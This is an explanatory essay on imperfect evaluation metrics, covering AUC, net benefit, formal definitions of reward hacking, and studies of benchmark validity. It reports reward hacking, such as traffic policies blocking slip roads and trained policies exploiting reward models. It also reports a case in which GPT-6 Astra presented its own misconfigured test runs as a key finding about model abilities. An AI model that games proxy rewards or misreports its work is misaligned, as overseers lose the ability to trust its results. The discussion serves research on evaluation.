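A developer who publishes a benchmark can't know how serious an error will be for each person who uses the results. In medicine, this varies with the patient and the hospital. Doctors from several countries suggested thresholds for ADNEX ranging from 5%, which means accepting 19 unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour, to 40%, which means accepting 1.5. A standard metric at least lets people compare models before they have decided how to weigh the errors.

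*Performance Evaluation in Machine Learning* (Flach, 2019) defends leaving the final choice of classifier to users who know their own costs. A *ROC curve* plots the share of real cases that a classifier catches against the share of other cases that it wrongly flags, as the threshold moves. Researchers can use these curves to discard any classifier that would be a worse choice whatever the costs. As with Lorenz curves, the comparison is settled if one curve lies entirely above the other, but not if they cross.

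The AUC summarizes this curve in one number. Dyrland and colleagues reject it as a way to choose a classifier, because when two curves cross, the more useful classifier can have the smaller area. Responding to similar complaints, Van Calster and colleagues say that the AUC isn't supposed to reflect costs and that it correctly measures how well a model separates the two groups of patients. These positions are compatible, because the AUC describes that ability soundly, but a buyer who treats it as a score for a particular decision may choose the wrong model.

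Another defence is that some standard metrics already average over the possible balances between the two kinds of error. Flach explains that the Brier score equals the expected loss if every balance is equally likely. That assumption is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about the decision, but doctors using ADNEX have ruled out thresholds above 40%. The Brier score still gives those thresholds more than half of the weight.

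Dyrland and colleagues defend accuracy along the same lines. If the evaluator is equally uncertain about the values attached to both classes, the average of all the possible utilities ranks classifiers exactly as accuracy does. They also simulated a million comparisons between fairly good classifiers, with the true utilities drawn at random. Accuracy put 8.7% of the pairs in the wrong order, fewer than any other popular metric they tried. Rough estimates of the utilities, typically wrong by about a tenth of the full scale, put 4% in the wrong order. These percentages depend on the problems and classifiers they chose to simulate, and they describe their answer as cursory. Still, the result suggests that using rough estimates of the utilities can be better than using none.

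Researchers often don't explain why they chose a metric. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz examined 42 papers that introduced shared tasks in language processing. In 73.8% of them, the organizers gave no argument for their metric or only a stock phrase such as "as is standard". Opitz doesn't think a perfect metric exists, and suggests naming several winners when nobody can make a strong case for one measure. In a 2017 contest to classify tweets as positive, negative or neutral, the two official winners had the highest average recall across the three classes. The fifth-place system had the best accuracy of the top eight, and its recall was between 64% and 70% in every class, while one of the winners ranged from 51% to 88%. Someone who didn't know what mix of tweets to expect might well have preferred the fifth-place system.

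People who can't agree on exact costs may still agree on a range. Van Calster and colleagues recommend *net benefit*, which subtracts a weighted share of false positives from the share of true positives:

$$\text{net benefit} = TP - FP \times \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

At the 10% threshold, ADNEX had a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman the more extensive surgery and zero for giving it to none. ADNEX also had a higher net benefit than both policies at every other threshold between 5% and 40%. So a doctor who would accept 19 unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour and one who would accept fewer than two can agree that using the model is better than either policy.

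## What it means for a metric to be imperfect

A factory that chose its component sorter by accuracy would pick the one that loses money, and a hospital that chose a tumour model by F1 could pick the one with less accurate risk estimates. In both cases the problem is clear enough to tell which solution is better, but the metric ranks them in the wrong order.

Write $m(a)$ for the score that a metric gives to solution $a$. The metric is *perfect* on a set of solutions if, for every pair $a$ and $b$ in the set,

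$$m(a) > m(b) \quad \text{exactly when } a \text{ is the better solution.}$$

It is *imperfect* on that set if this fails for at least one pair, which can happen in three ways.

| Solution quality | Scores | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ is better than $b$ | $m(a) < m(b)$ | Reversal |
| $a$ is better than $b$ | $m(a) = m(b)$ | False tie |
| $a$ and $b$ are equally good | $m(a) \neq m(b)$ | False difference |

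A buyer who trusts a reversal gets the worse solution. A false tie leaves the choice to chance, as when two assistants both refuse 20% of requests but only one refuses the right ones. A false difference doesn't lower the quality of what the buyer gets, but it may lead them to pay extra for a solution that is no better.

### Errors that more testing doesn't remove

Two models' scores can also come out in the wrong order by chance. Suppose one model would answer 72% of an endless supply of exam questions correctly and another would answer 70%. If each model gets 100 questions of its own, the weaker one scores higher about 35% of the time. With 10,000 questions each, that happens about 0.1% of the time.

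The definition of a perfect metric excludes sampling noise by using the score that a solution would get in an unlimited test. If the metric is problems solved, an assistant that pays every customer $200 to drop their complaint will beat a more sensible one, and a larger test only makes that result more certain.

In search-engine research, *Assessing top-k preferences* (2020) uses *consistency* for how closely two measures agree on the order of systems, and *sensitivity* for the share of pairs of systems that a significance test can separate under a given measure. High sensitivity is not evidence that the order is right. For example, average reply length would probably separate most pairs of customer-service assistants after a few hundred conversations, but it wouldn't show which assistant is better.

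### The same metric on another set, or for another problem

A metric can be perfect on one set of solutions and imperfect on a slightly larger one. In *Cleaning and Structuring the Label Space of the iMet Collection 2020*, Nguyen and Kim (2021) trained a model to label photographs of museum objects with any of 3,474 attributes, such as "black chalk" or "roses". Half the photographs have four attributes or fewer, so the correct answer for nearly every attribute is "no". The model's accuracy was 99.85%, while a program that never assigned any attribute would have scored 99.86%. Accuracy might still rank a group of trained models correctly, but it fails to do so once the group includes that program.

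Whether a metric is imperfect depends as much on the problem as on the set. In *AUC*, Ling, Huang and Zhang compare two classifiers that each sort ten cases by how likely they are to be positive and label the top five as positive. Suppose the cases are people, and the five who are actually positive would buy a product if someone phoned them.

| | Buyers' places in the list | AUC | Accuracy | Buyers in the top 3 | Buyers in the top 5 |
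|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 3 | 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 | 0.84 | 60% | 3 | 3 |
| Classifier 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 10 | 0.64 | 80% | 2 | 4 |

AUC ranks Classifier 3 above Classifier 4, and accuracy ranks them the other way round. A company that can make only three calls should use Classifier 3, but one that can make five should use Classifier 4. The classifiers and metrics are the same in both cases, so calling AUC or accuracy imperfect makes little sense without saying what the company is trying to do.

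### Counting the pairs

Metrics that fail on some pairs can still differ a great deal in how often they fail. Huang and Ling (2005), in *Using AUC and accuracy in evaluating learning algorithms*, set out formal criteria for comparing two measures. One of them, which Ling and Huang had defined earlier with Zhang, is the *degree of consistency*. If $R$ is the set of pairs that both measures put in the same order and $S$ is the set that they put in opposite orders, it is

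$$C = \frac{|R|}{|R| + |S|}.$$

The count excludes pairs that tie on either measure. The formula compares two metrics, but it also works with the order of solution quality in place of one of them. The table uses it this way for four solutions and two metrics.

| Solution | Quality | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| X | 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Y | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Z | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
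| **Pairs in the right order** | | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| **Reversals** | | X–Z and Y–Z | W–X |
| **False ties** | | X–Y | none |
| **Degree of consistency** | | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| **Highest-scoring solution** | | W (the best) | X (second best) |

Metric 2 ranks far more pairs correctly, but someone who wants the best solution should use Metric 1. If W goes off the market, that buyer should use Metric 2 instead, because Metric 1 then ranks Z, the worst solution, first, while Metric 2 ranks X, the best one left, first.

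The degree of consistency can't show this because it gives every pair equal weight, regardless of which pair the decision depends on. It also counts the reversal of W and X, which are one unit of quality apart, as heavily as the reversal of X and Z, which are two units apart. Dropping the ties also makes Metric 1 look slightly better. If a false tie counted as a failure, its degree of consistency would be 3/6.

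Ling and colleagues used the formula to argue that AUC is a better measure than accuracy. They listed every possible ordering of 16 cases, half of them positive, and compared the orderings in pairs. AUC and accuracy agreed on about 55.4 million pairs and disagreed on 3.9 million, a consistency of 0.935. Pairs that tied on accuracy but not on AUC were 18.9 times as common as pairs that tied on AUC but not on accuracy. They call one measure better than another if the consistency is above 0.5 and this ratio is above 1.

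That shows AUC mostly agrees with accuracy and makes finer distinctions, but it doesn't show that the finer distinctions are right. For the company with five calls to make, any two lists with four buyers in the top five are equally good, so a gap in AUC between them doesn't reflect a difference in their value to the company. Ling and colleagues themselves point out that a measure with more possible values isn't necessarily more discriminating. A person's weight, for example, has more possible values than their number of siblings, but the two are unrelated.

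Disagreement between metrics is more informative than agreement, because two metrics that agree may both be wrong. *Quantifying discriminability of evaluation metrics in link prediction for real networks* (2024) describes a large study of algorithms that predict missing connections in a network, in which one algorithm could beat another on one metric and lose to it on a different one. If both metrics are scores for the same problem, at least one of them must be wrong about that pair of algorithms.

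Several imperfect metrics can be better than one. Goswami, Challu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection*, had to choose between programs that look for unusual events in a stream of data, without any examples of real events to test them on. One metric they used instead was how well a program predicts the data, which is imperfect because a good program should predict badly when something unusual happens. They proved that if every metric does better than chance and the metrics err independently, the combined ranking becomes less likely to get any given pair wrong as the number of metrics grows. For instance, if three independent metrics each rank a pair correctly 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. The weak point is the assumption of independence, since three metrics that all reward long answers will probably make the same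 mistakes.

### One definition, one optimum, several rankings

Two metrics can rank imperfect solutions differently even when both are derived from the same clear definition of a perfect one, so a clear definition doesn't make a metric safe. Suppose a four-page leaflet should contain no misprints. One draft has three misprints, all on the same page, and another has one on each page. Counting all the misprints favours the first draft, by 3 to 4. Counting only those on the worst page favours the second, by 1 to 3. Both counts fit the definition, since they reach zero only when the leaflet has no misprints.

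Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, found the same thing in machine learning. They studied *modularity*, which requires a model to store separate features of an object, such as its colour and shape, in separate parts of its internal code. They wrote this requirement as a logical statement and converted it into metrics by replacing "for all" with a maximum, a mean or a mean square. They proved that these metrics give a perfect value to exactly the models that satisfy the definition.

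Metrics that agree on the optimum can rank imperfect solutions differently. In tests on deliberately faulty models, a metric based on variance scored a fault called "rotation" at 0.80 and one called "duplicate" at 0.67, where 1 is perfect. A metric based on the radius of the smallest sphere around a set of codes reversed the order, scoring them at 0.22 and 0.24. Zhang and Sugiyama note that such differences can lead to different risk preferences and sensitivity to outliers when developers train models on these metrics. A proof about the optimum is useful, but it doesn't rule out reversals among imperfect solutions, which are what people usually have to choose between.

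### A perfect ranking with the wrong distances

Whether a metric is perfect depends only on how it orders solutions. *Evaluation of Performance Measures for Classifiers Comparison* (2011) likewise treats two measures as equivalent for comparing classifiers if they rank the classifiers alike, even when their values differ. Scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for W, X, Y and Z are therefore perfect on these four solutions, even though they make the step from X to W look four times as large as the step from Y to X, when the two steps are equal.

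This matters to a buyer who has to decide whether W is worth twice the price of X, but not to one who wants the best solution regardless of price.

The sizes of the differences between scores also matter when people can mix solutions. Suppose a company can give all its customers X, or give half of them W and the other half Z. The mixture has an average quality of 2.5, against 3 for X, but an average score of 0.6, against 0.5 for X. The metric was perfect on the four individual solutions, but it gives the worse option a higher score once the company can combine them.

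### When two reward functions never reverse each other

Mixing is routine in *reinforcement learning*, in which an AI system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *policy* is a rule that sets the probability of each action in each situation, or *state*. Its value is the total reward it earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they often train the system on a *proxy*, a simpler reward function used in place of the true one.

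Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy can never mislead. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the values of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains a pair $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A pair of functions is hackable if it has at least one reversal, and *unhackable* otherwise. Being unhackable is a weaker requirement than being perfect, because an unhackable proxy may still contain false ties or false differences. Two kinds of unhackable pair are uninteresting. Skalse and colleagues call a pair *equivalent* if both functions put all the policies in the same order, and *trivial* if one function gives every policy the same value.

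In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is truly worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic gives 1 point for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which reverses their true order. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom causes no reversal, because any larger set of rooms scores at least as much as any smaller one.

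A proxy that is safe when the robot either cleans a room or doesn't can become unsafe if the robot can act at random. With the proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom, cleaning just the attic is worth 1 point on both the true function and the proxy. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom half the time is truly worth 1.5 points on average, but scores only 0.5 on the proxy. The worse behavior therefore gets the higher proxy score.

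The reason is that value is linear. For a reward function $R$,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the *visit count*, the discounted number of times that the policy is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$. The rewards act as fixed weights on the visit counts. Suppose the robot cleans each room half the time. Cleaning the bedroom 5 percentage points less often and the kitchen 10 points more often raises the true value by 0.05 and lowers the proxy value by 0.05. If small changes are possible in every direction, one like this exists for any two reward functions, unless one of them never changes or the two always rise and fall together.

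Skalse and colleagues' first theorem makes this precise for environments with finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and no unreachable states. If a set of policies contains an open set (roughly, a policy and every policy sufficiently similar to it), then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set of policies are equivalent on it. The set of all policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state meets this condition. In the abstract, they state the result more loosely, as requiring one of the functions to be constant, but the theorem also allows equivalent functions.

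The theorem still applies if we rule out bad policies and keep only those whose value is within a fixed margin of the best, however small that margin is. It also applies to policies that are almost but not quite deterministic.

Finite sets of policies are different because they have gaps between the policies. A designer can gradually adjust the true reward function and stop when a pair of policies first ties, just before the pair changes places. The resulting proxy has a false tie but no reversal. In their second theorem, Skalse and colleagues prove that such a proxy, neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, always exists for a finite set in which at least two policies have different visit counts. This covers the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment.

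The condition turned out to be slightly too weak. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the visit counts must also not all lie on one straight line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy is equivalent if it puts them in the same order, hackable if it reverses them and trivial if it ties them, leaving no interesting proxy. The correction hardly affects practice, but both versions guarantee only that a safe proxy exists, not that a particular one is safe. A proxy that counts only the attic still fails on a finite set.

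*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also applies the definition of a reversal to *world models*, the simulations that some AI systems use to plan. A simulation that mispredicts the consequences of actions can make the worse of two plans look better. With world models, there is no guarantee for a finite set of policies, even under the corrected conditions, because value isn't linear in the simulation's probabilities.

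### Is one reversal too many?

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It counts a reversal even if training would never reach the policies involved. A robot learning to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change and get a low score for it, but that reversal is not a practical concern. They suggest that later definitions could ignore pairs of policies whose true values are close, or weight reversals by how likely training is to reach them. They still conclude that reward functions learned from human judgments are almost certainly hackable, and that people should test the resulting policies before using them.

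Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make the objection more forcefully in *Correlated Proxies*. They say that a proxy is unhackable only if it equals the true reward up to scaling, and they call this requirement "clearly too restrictive". The theorem implies roughly the same requirement for the set of all policies, though finite sets of policies allow other unhackable proxies. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to track what they want under some familiar kind of behaviour.

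Their definition therefore starts from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy qualifies if its rewards have a positive correlation $r$ with the true rewards across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys because the two are correlated in normal driving. Self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the motorway slip roads. This let traffic already on the motorway flow freely, but the cars stuck behind the self-driving cars waited indefinitely.

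This standard compares only the trained policy with the base policy. In the four-solution example, Metric 2 leads the company to choose X. Assuming the metric meets the correlation condition, the reversal of W and X doesn't count as hacking if the company was using Y or Z before, because X is an improvement. It would count if the company had been using W.

The definition also leads to a guarantee. Let $g$ be the gain in proxy reward over the base policy and $h$ the gain in true reward, each in units of its standard deviation under the base policy. If the trained policy does only things that the base policy sometimes does, then

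$$h \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

$\chi^2$ measures how far the trained policy's visits differ from the base policy's. It is zero if they are identical, and 99 if the trained policy always does something that the base policy does 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 2 and a $\chi^2$ of 5, the true reward must rise by at least 0.82. If $\chi^2$ is 20 instead, the bound is −0.85, so the true reward may fall.

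Laidlaw and colleagues used this result to train policies with a penalty for straying from the base policy. In the traffic simulation, the base policy's true reward was about −2,280. Training on the proxy alone lowered it to about −57,000, while training with the most successful form of the penalty raised it to about −1,150. These are good results, but the test for hacking compares a policy with the base policy, so it is easy to pass when the base policy is poor. In their experiment on language models, they used a large reward model in place of the true reward, but found that enough training could exploit that model too.

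More recent work has adjusted both the guarantee and the definition. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that the correlation puts no limit on the true reward for anything that the base policy never does, and a system under heavy training may well end up there. They train each policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. Their version of the bound,

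$$h \ge r g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)(\chi^2 - g^2)},$$

raises the guaranteed gain in the example from 0.82 to 1.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, compare the trained policy with the best possible one instead of a base policy. They call a proxy *misspecified* if the best policy for the proxy earns less true reward than the best policy for the true reward. Metric 2 is misspecified in this sense, but Metric 1 isn't. They also argue that a few corrections may be enough to repair a bad proxy, and that the errors to look for are mostly rewards that are too high. Metric 2 is a good example, since lowering X's score from 0.9 to 0.7 would make the metric perfect on the four solutions. Their method finds such errors by asking people to compare the trained policy's behaviour with a reference policy's.

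These definitions are easy to confuse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says that a reward is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true order of preference. This is close to the definition of an imperfect metric used here and much stricter than Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' use of "misspecified". It also credits Skalse and colleagues with defining reward hacking as a fall in true performance under training, although their formal definition requires only that a reversal exists. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) stresses that knowing two reward functions are hackable doesn't show whether the trained policy will be good, bad or disastrous.

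The strict standard suits a public benchmark, because its designers can't foresee every solution it will score or every choice it will inform, and any reversal might matter to somebody. The lenient standard is enough for a company replacing one system with another, which only needs to be right about that pair.

### When people disagree about quality

All of these definitions assume a true order of quality, but often there isn't a single agreed order. In *EuroExec* (2026), experts judged AI systems' answers to decisions that European executives face, using a scoring rubric, a checklist and a direct ranking. A single expert's results agreed more closely across the three methods than different experts' results agreed with each other. The correlation between pairs of evaluations was 0.52 for the checklist and 0.29 for the rubric. A metric that perfectly matched one expert's order would therefore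 contain reversals relative to another's.

When people rank outcomes differently, a metric is imperfect relative to a particular ranking, and anyone who calls it imperfect has to say whose ranking they mean. If an airline wants to pay less compensation and its passengers want to receive more, a metric that scores an average payment of $70 above one of $91 ranks the two correctly for the airline and backwards for the passengers. Such disagreements often arise because people weight goals differently.

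An order can also be incomplete, even for one person. Someone might call a classifier better only if it does at least as well at every threshold and better at some, and have no view when two ROC curves cross. AUC never reverses that order, because a curve that is higher throughout also has a larger area under it. When the curves cross, AUC still ranks the classifiers, but that ranking needs a separate justification because the person's order doesn't rank them.

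Giving two systems equal scores can misrepresent a user's indecision between them. Suppose one system has precision and recall of 0.5 each, another has precision of 0.6 and recall of 0.4, and a user can't choose between them. If both get the same score, then a slightly improved system with 0.51 on both measures must score higher than the first, and so also higher than the second. But the user may well be just as undecided between the improved system and the second one. A single score can only rank one system above another or tie them, so an evaluator who wants to respect the indecision has to report the separate measures or say which pairs are undecided.

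Combining several people's orders can create a problem that none of them had alone. Suppose three experts rank three answers as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | K | L | M |
| Expert 2 | L | M | K |
| Expert 3 | M | K | L |

Two of the three experts prefer K to L, two prefer L to M, and two prefer M to K. No set of scores can match the majority on all three pairs, because K would have to score higher than L, L higher than M, and M higher than K. Every metric is therefore imperfect relative to the majority's view. Rules for combining rankings don't remove the conflict. The *Borda method*, which Goswami and colleagues used for their anomaly detectors, gives each answer points for its place in every ranking, and here all three answers tie. The *Kemeny rule* selects the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements, but three orders tie, and each overrules two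 of the three experts on one pair.

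## Tests of whether higher-scoring AI systems are better

To find out whether a metric is imperfect, researchers need a quality ranking that doesn't come from the metric. They can create one by damaging a good solution, so they know which version is worse. They can also ask experts to rank solutions, or measure the same goal in a second way and check whether the ranking stays the same.

### Damaged explanations

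Many prediction models are too complicated for people to follow, so researchers use other programs to explain them. For a model that predicts wine quality, an explanation might be a set of curves, one for each feature, such as alcohol or acidity, showing how the prediction changes with that feature. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tested six metrics for judging such explanations, including one of their own.

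They took explanations from four methods, for four types of model and 13 datasets, and damaged the curves by known amounts. They either added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, 1 or 2 times that of the curve's own values, or shuffled the values along the curve, so that the effect of strong wine might appear where the effect of weak wine belonged. The intact explanation is therefore always the better one. The table shows how often each metric ranked it higher, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

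| Metric | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 | Noise 2 | Shuffled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94.0% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Selbæk and Hammer's metric | 93.2% | 96.2% | 98.1% | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Max-sensitivity | 95.7% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| Infidelity | 75.7% | 88.7% | 96.2% | 34.7% | 73.8% |
| Sparseness | 36.8% | 36.1% | 36.4% | 29.1% | 34.6% |
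| Complexity | 34.1% | 33.3% | 33.8% | 28.3% | 32.4% |

Complexity and sparseness did worse than guessing at every level of damage. Both measure how an explanation divides the credit for a prediction among the features. Sparseness is the Gini index, the same formula that economists apply to incomes, except that here a higher value counts as better. Complexity is the entropy of the features' shares $p_j$,

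$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j,$$

and a lower value counts as better. Suppose three features contribute 4, 3 and 3 to a prediction. The Gini index is 0.07 and the entropy is 1.09. If noise happens to inflate the first contribution to 8, the Gini index rises to 0.24 and the entropy falls to 0.98, so both metrics treat the damage as an improvement. Selbæk and Hammer explain the results in this way: noise tends to inflate whichever feature it happens to favour, which concentrates the credit.

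These reversals come from using a descriptive metric as a score. Some readers will value a concentrated explanation because it is easier to understand, but it can be completely wrong about the model.

Infidelity performed well with heavy noise but usually failed on the shuffled curves. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values, and infidelity responds mostly to the sizes.

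Selbæk and Hammer's own metric adds up the curves to make predictions and checks how closely these match the model's predictions on new data. It beat faithfulness correlation, the best existing metric, on only three of the 13 datasets, and the overall difference was not significant ($p = 0.371$). They conclude that their metric is not better. They also point out that their test damaged curves, which suits some metrics more than others, so a test that damaged something else might rank the metrics differently.

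A metric can get a high percentage on this test and still score useless explanations well. Max-sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, with less change counted as better. An explanation that gave every feature the same fixed contribution for every wine would never change, so it would get a perfect value despite being useless. Max-sensitivity did well here because noise and shuffling make curves jagged, and the test included no explanations damaged by flattening.

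The pairs were also easy to judge, because each consisted of an explanation and a spoiled copy of it. Users normally have to choose between different explanation methods. When faithfulness correlation and Selbæk and Hammer's metric each ranked the four methods on the same model, the correlation between their rankings averaged only 0.45. Both metrics detect damage almost perfectly, but at least one of them must often rank the methods incorrectly.

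Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMetrics*, tested metrics for written answers with harmless changes as well as damage. They had a language model make some answers worse, and made other changes, such as rewording or reordering, that should leave quality the same. If $s$ is an answer's score on a scale from 0 to 1, they calculate

$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{share of answers with } s_{\text{worse}} < s_{\text{original}},$$

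$$\text{stability} = 1 - \text{average of } |s_{\text{original}} - s_{\text{same quality}}|.$$

The damaged answers reveal reversals and false ties, and the reworded ones reveal false differences. Both checks are needed, because a metric that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly stable but have zero sensitivity. The correct ranking is less certain than with noisy curves, since a language model used to damage an answer may sometimes leave it as good as before.

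### Code that passes its tests

Experts can test a metric by judging real solutions rather than deliberately damaged ones. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a change to the code, called a patch, and automatic tests check whether it solves the problem. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) how people who maintain such projects judged the patches.

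Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches that five models wrote for 95 of the problems. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know which patches came from people, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

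The models passed the tests on about 56% of the problems. The adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed. This is mostly a problem of false ties, in which a patch that maintainers would accept and one that they would reject both pass the tests.

The maintainers rejected some patches because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem, and others because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A patch that doesn't fix the problem is no use to anyone, but someone who needs a quick repair to a private program might not care about conventions. For that person, some of the falsely tied patches would be equally good.

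The test results also misrepresented some differences between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but the share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose. Many of the additional Opus 4 patches that passed had poor code quality. GPT-5 passed on 61 problems, almost the same as Opus 4, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker. The tests were still somewhat informative, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet with both the tests and the maintainers.

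METR also fitted straight lines to the models' results by release date. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test results, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR treats this as weak evidence, which seems right. The gap between the acceptance rate and the test results is much better established than the difference in how fast they rose.

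Tests can also reject good work. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But people had already screened this benchmark for unfair tests. OpenAI warns that tests taken from software projects can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. A sound patch that solved the problem differently could then fail, and so score lower than a poor imitation of the original that passed.

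The models may have been capable of meeting the maintainers' standard despite these results. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better instructions could probably fix many of the quality problems.

### Level on an index, 17 points apart by hand

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It also has models do some of its staff's work and grades the results by hand. The tasks include designing a graphic and planning a research project, and the rubric is based on what Epoch expects of employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

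In that round, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, did about equally well on the index and with the graders. Each met 65% of the rubric on average, and Epoch's Jaeho Lee gives their index scores as 164 and 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

In November, the next versions of the two models again scored about the same on the index. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% in the hand grading, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The index scores don't show this difference, which matters to someone who wants help with this kind of work.

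Whether the 17 points matter depends on how much of the work the customer wants to hand over. None of the six models in November met the standard for employees, so a company that wanted to stop checking the work would have to reject both leaders, and the 17 points wouldn't matter. An employee who plans to correct a draft would probably save time by starting with one from Fable 5.2.

The rubric is an imperfect metric. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% may reflect success on the easier items, and say that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of those results if a person had submitted them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Such a report could meet most items on a checklist and still mislead readers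 about the main result.

Eleven tasks are also few enough that a different selection might change the order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they thought it was bad at software engineering. Lee found a similar split in the previous versions, with GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the whole index but three points behind on software engineering. Two systems could have nearly the same overall score even though one is clearly better for a programmer and the other for a mathematician.

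### A second measure of the same goal

A second calculation can sometimes show, without experts, that a good score means little. Some researchers build programs that predict which of several algorithms will work best on a new problem. *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection* (Petelin, 2025) describes tests in which five algorithms search for the lowest point of a mathematical function, and the program estimates by how much each algorithm will miss it.

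One predictor used only the range of each function's values in a sample of points. On kinds of function absent from its training data, its squared error was about a tenth that of a baseline that always predicted the average miss. But when Petelin used the predictions to rank the five algorithms, the predictor did no better than the baseline.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Algorithm 1 misses by 1 on a function with small values and by 1,000 on one with large values. Algorithm 2 misses by 1.2 and 1,200. A predictor given only each function's scale predicts misses of 1.1 and 1,100 for both algorithms, with a mean squared error of about 5,000. Always predicting the overall average miss, about 550, gives a mean squared error of about 307,000. The first predictor scores about 60 times better, but it can't help anyone choose between the algorithms because it predicts the same misses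 for both.

The tenfold gap in squared error is misleading for someone who wants to pick an algorithm. Squared error measures how well a predictor anticipates the size of a miss, which is useful to someone who needs to know that size. The lack of a significant difference in ranking doesn't prove that the predictors are equally good, but the gap in squared error gives no reason to expect a difference.

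Petelin found another false difference by making the test harder. The functions come in 24 classes, and researchers often test a predictor on new variants of the classes it was trained on. On such tests, a predictor given only the name of a function's class put about 5% of pairs of algorithms in the wrong order. A predictor given 85 detailed features got 10% wrong, and one that always gave the algorithms' average ranks got about 30% wrong. When the test used classes that were not in the training data, the three did about equally well.

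Petelin compares this to an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs showed snow. The easier test measures how well a predictor recognizes a familiar function. That would be enough for a user whose problems all came from those 24 classes, but people want these predictors for new problems.

Some researchers directly measure the result that people want from an AI model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study in which people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight.

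This is good evidence that the newer model was more useful for that task, because the participants were trying to improve running time. But this is only one task, and few jobs produce a number that matches the goal so closely.

### Human judges make mistakes too

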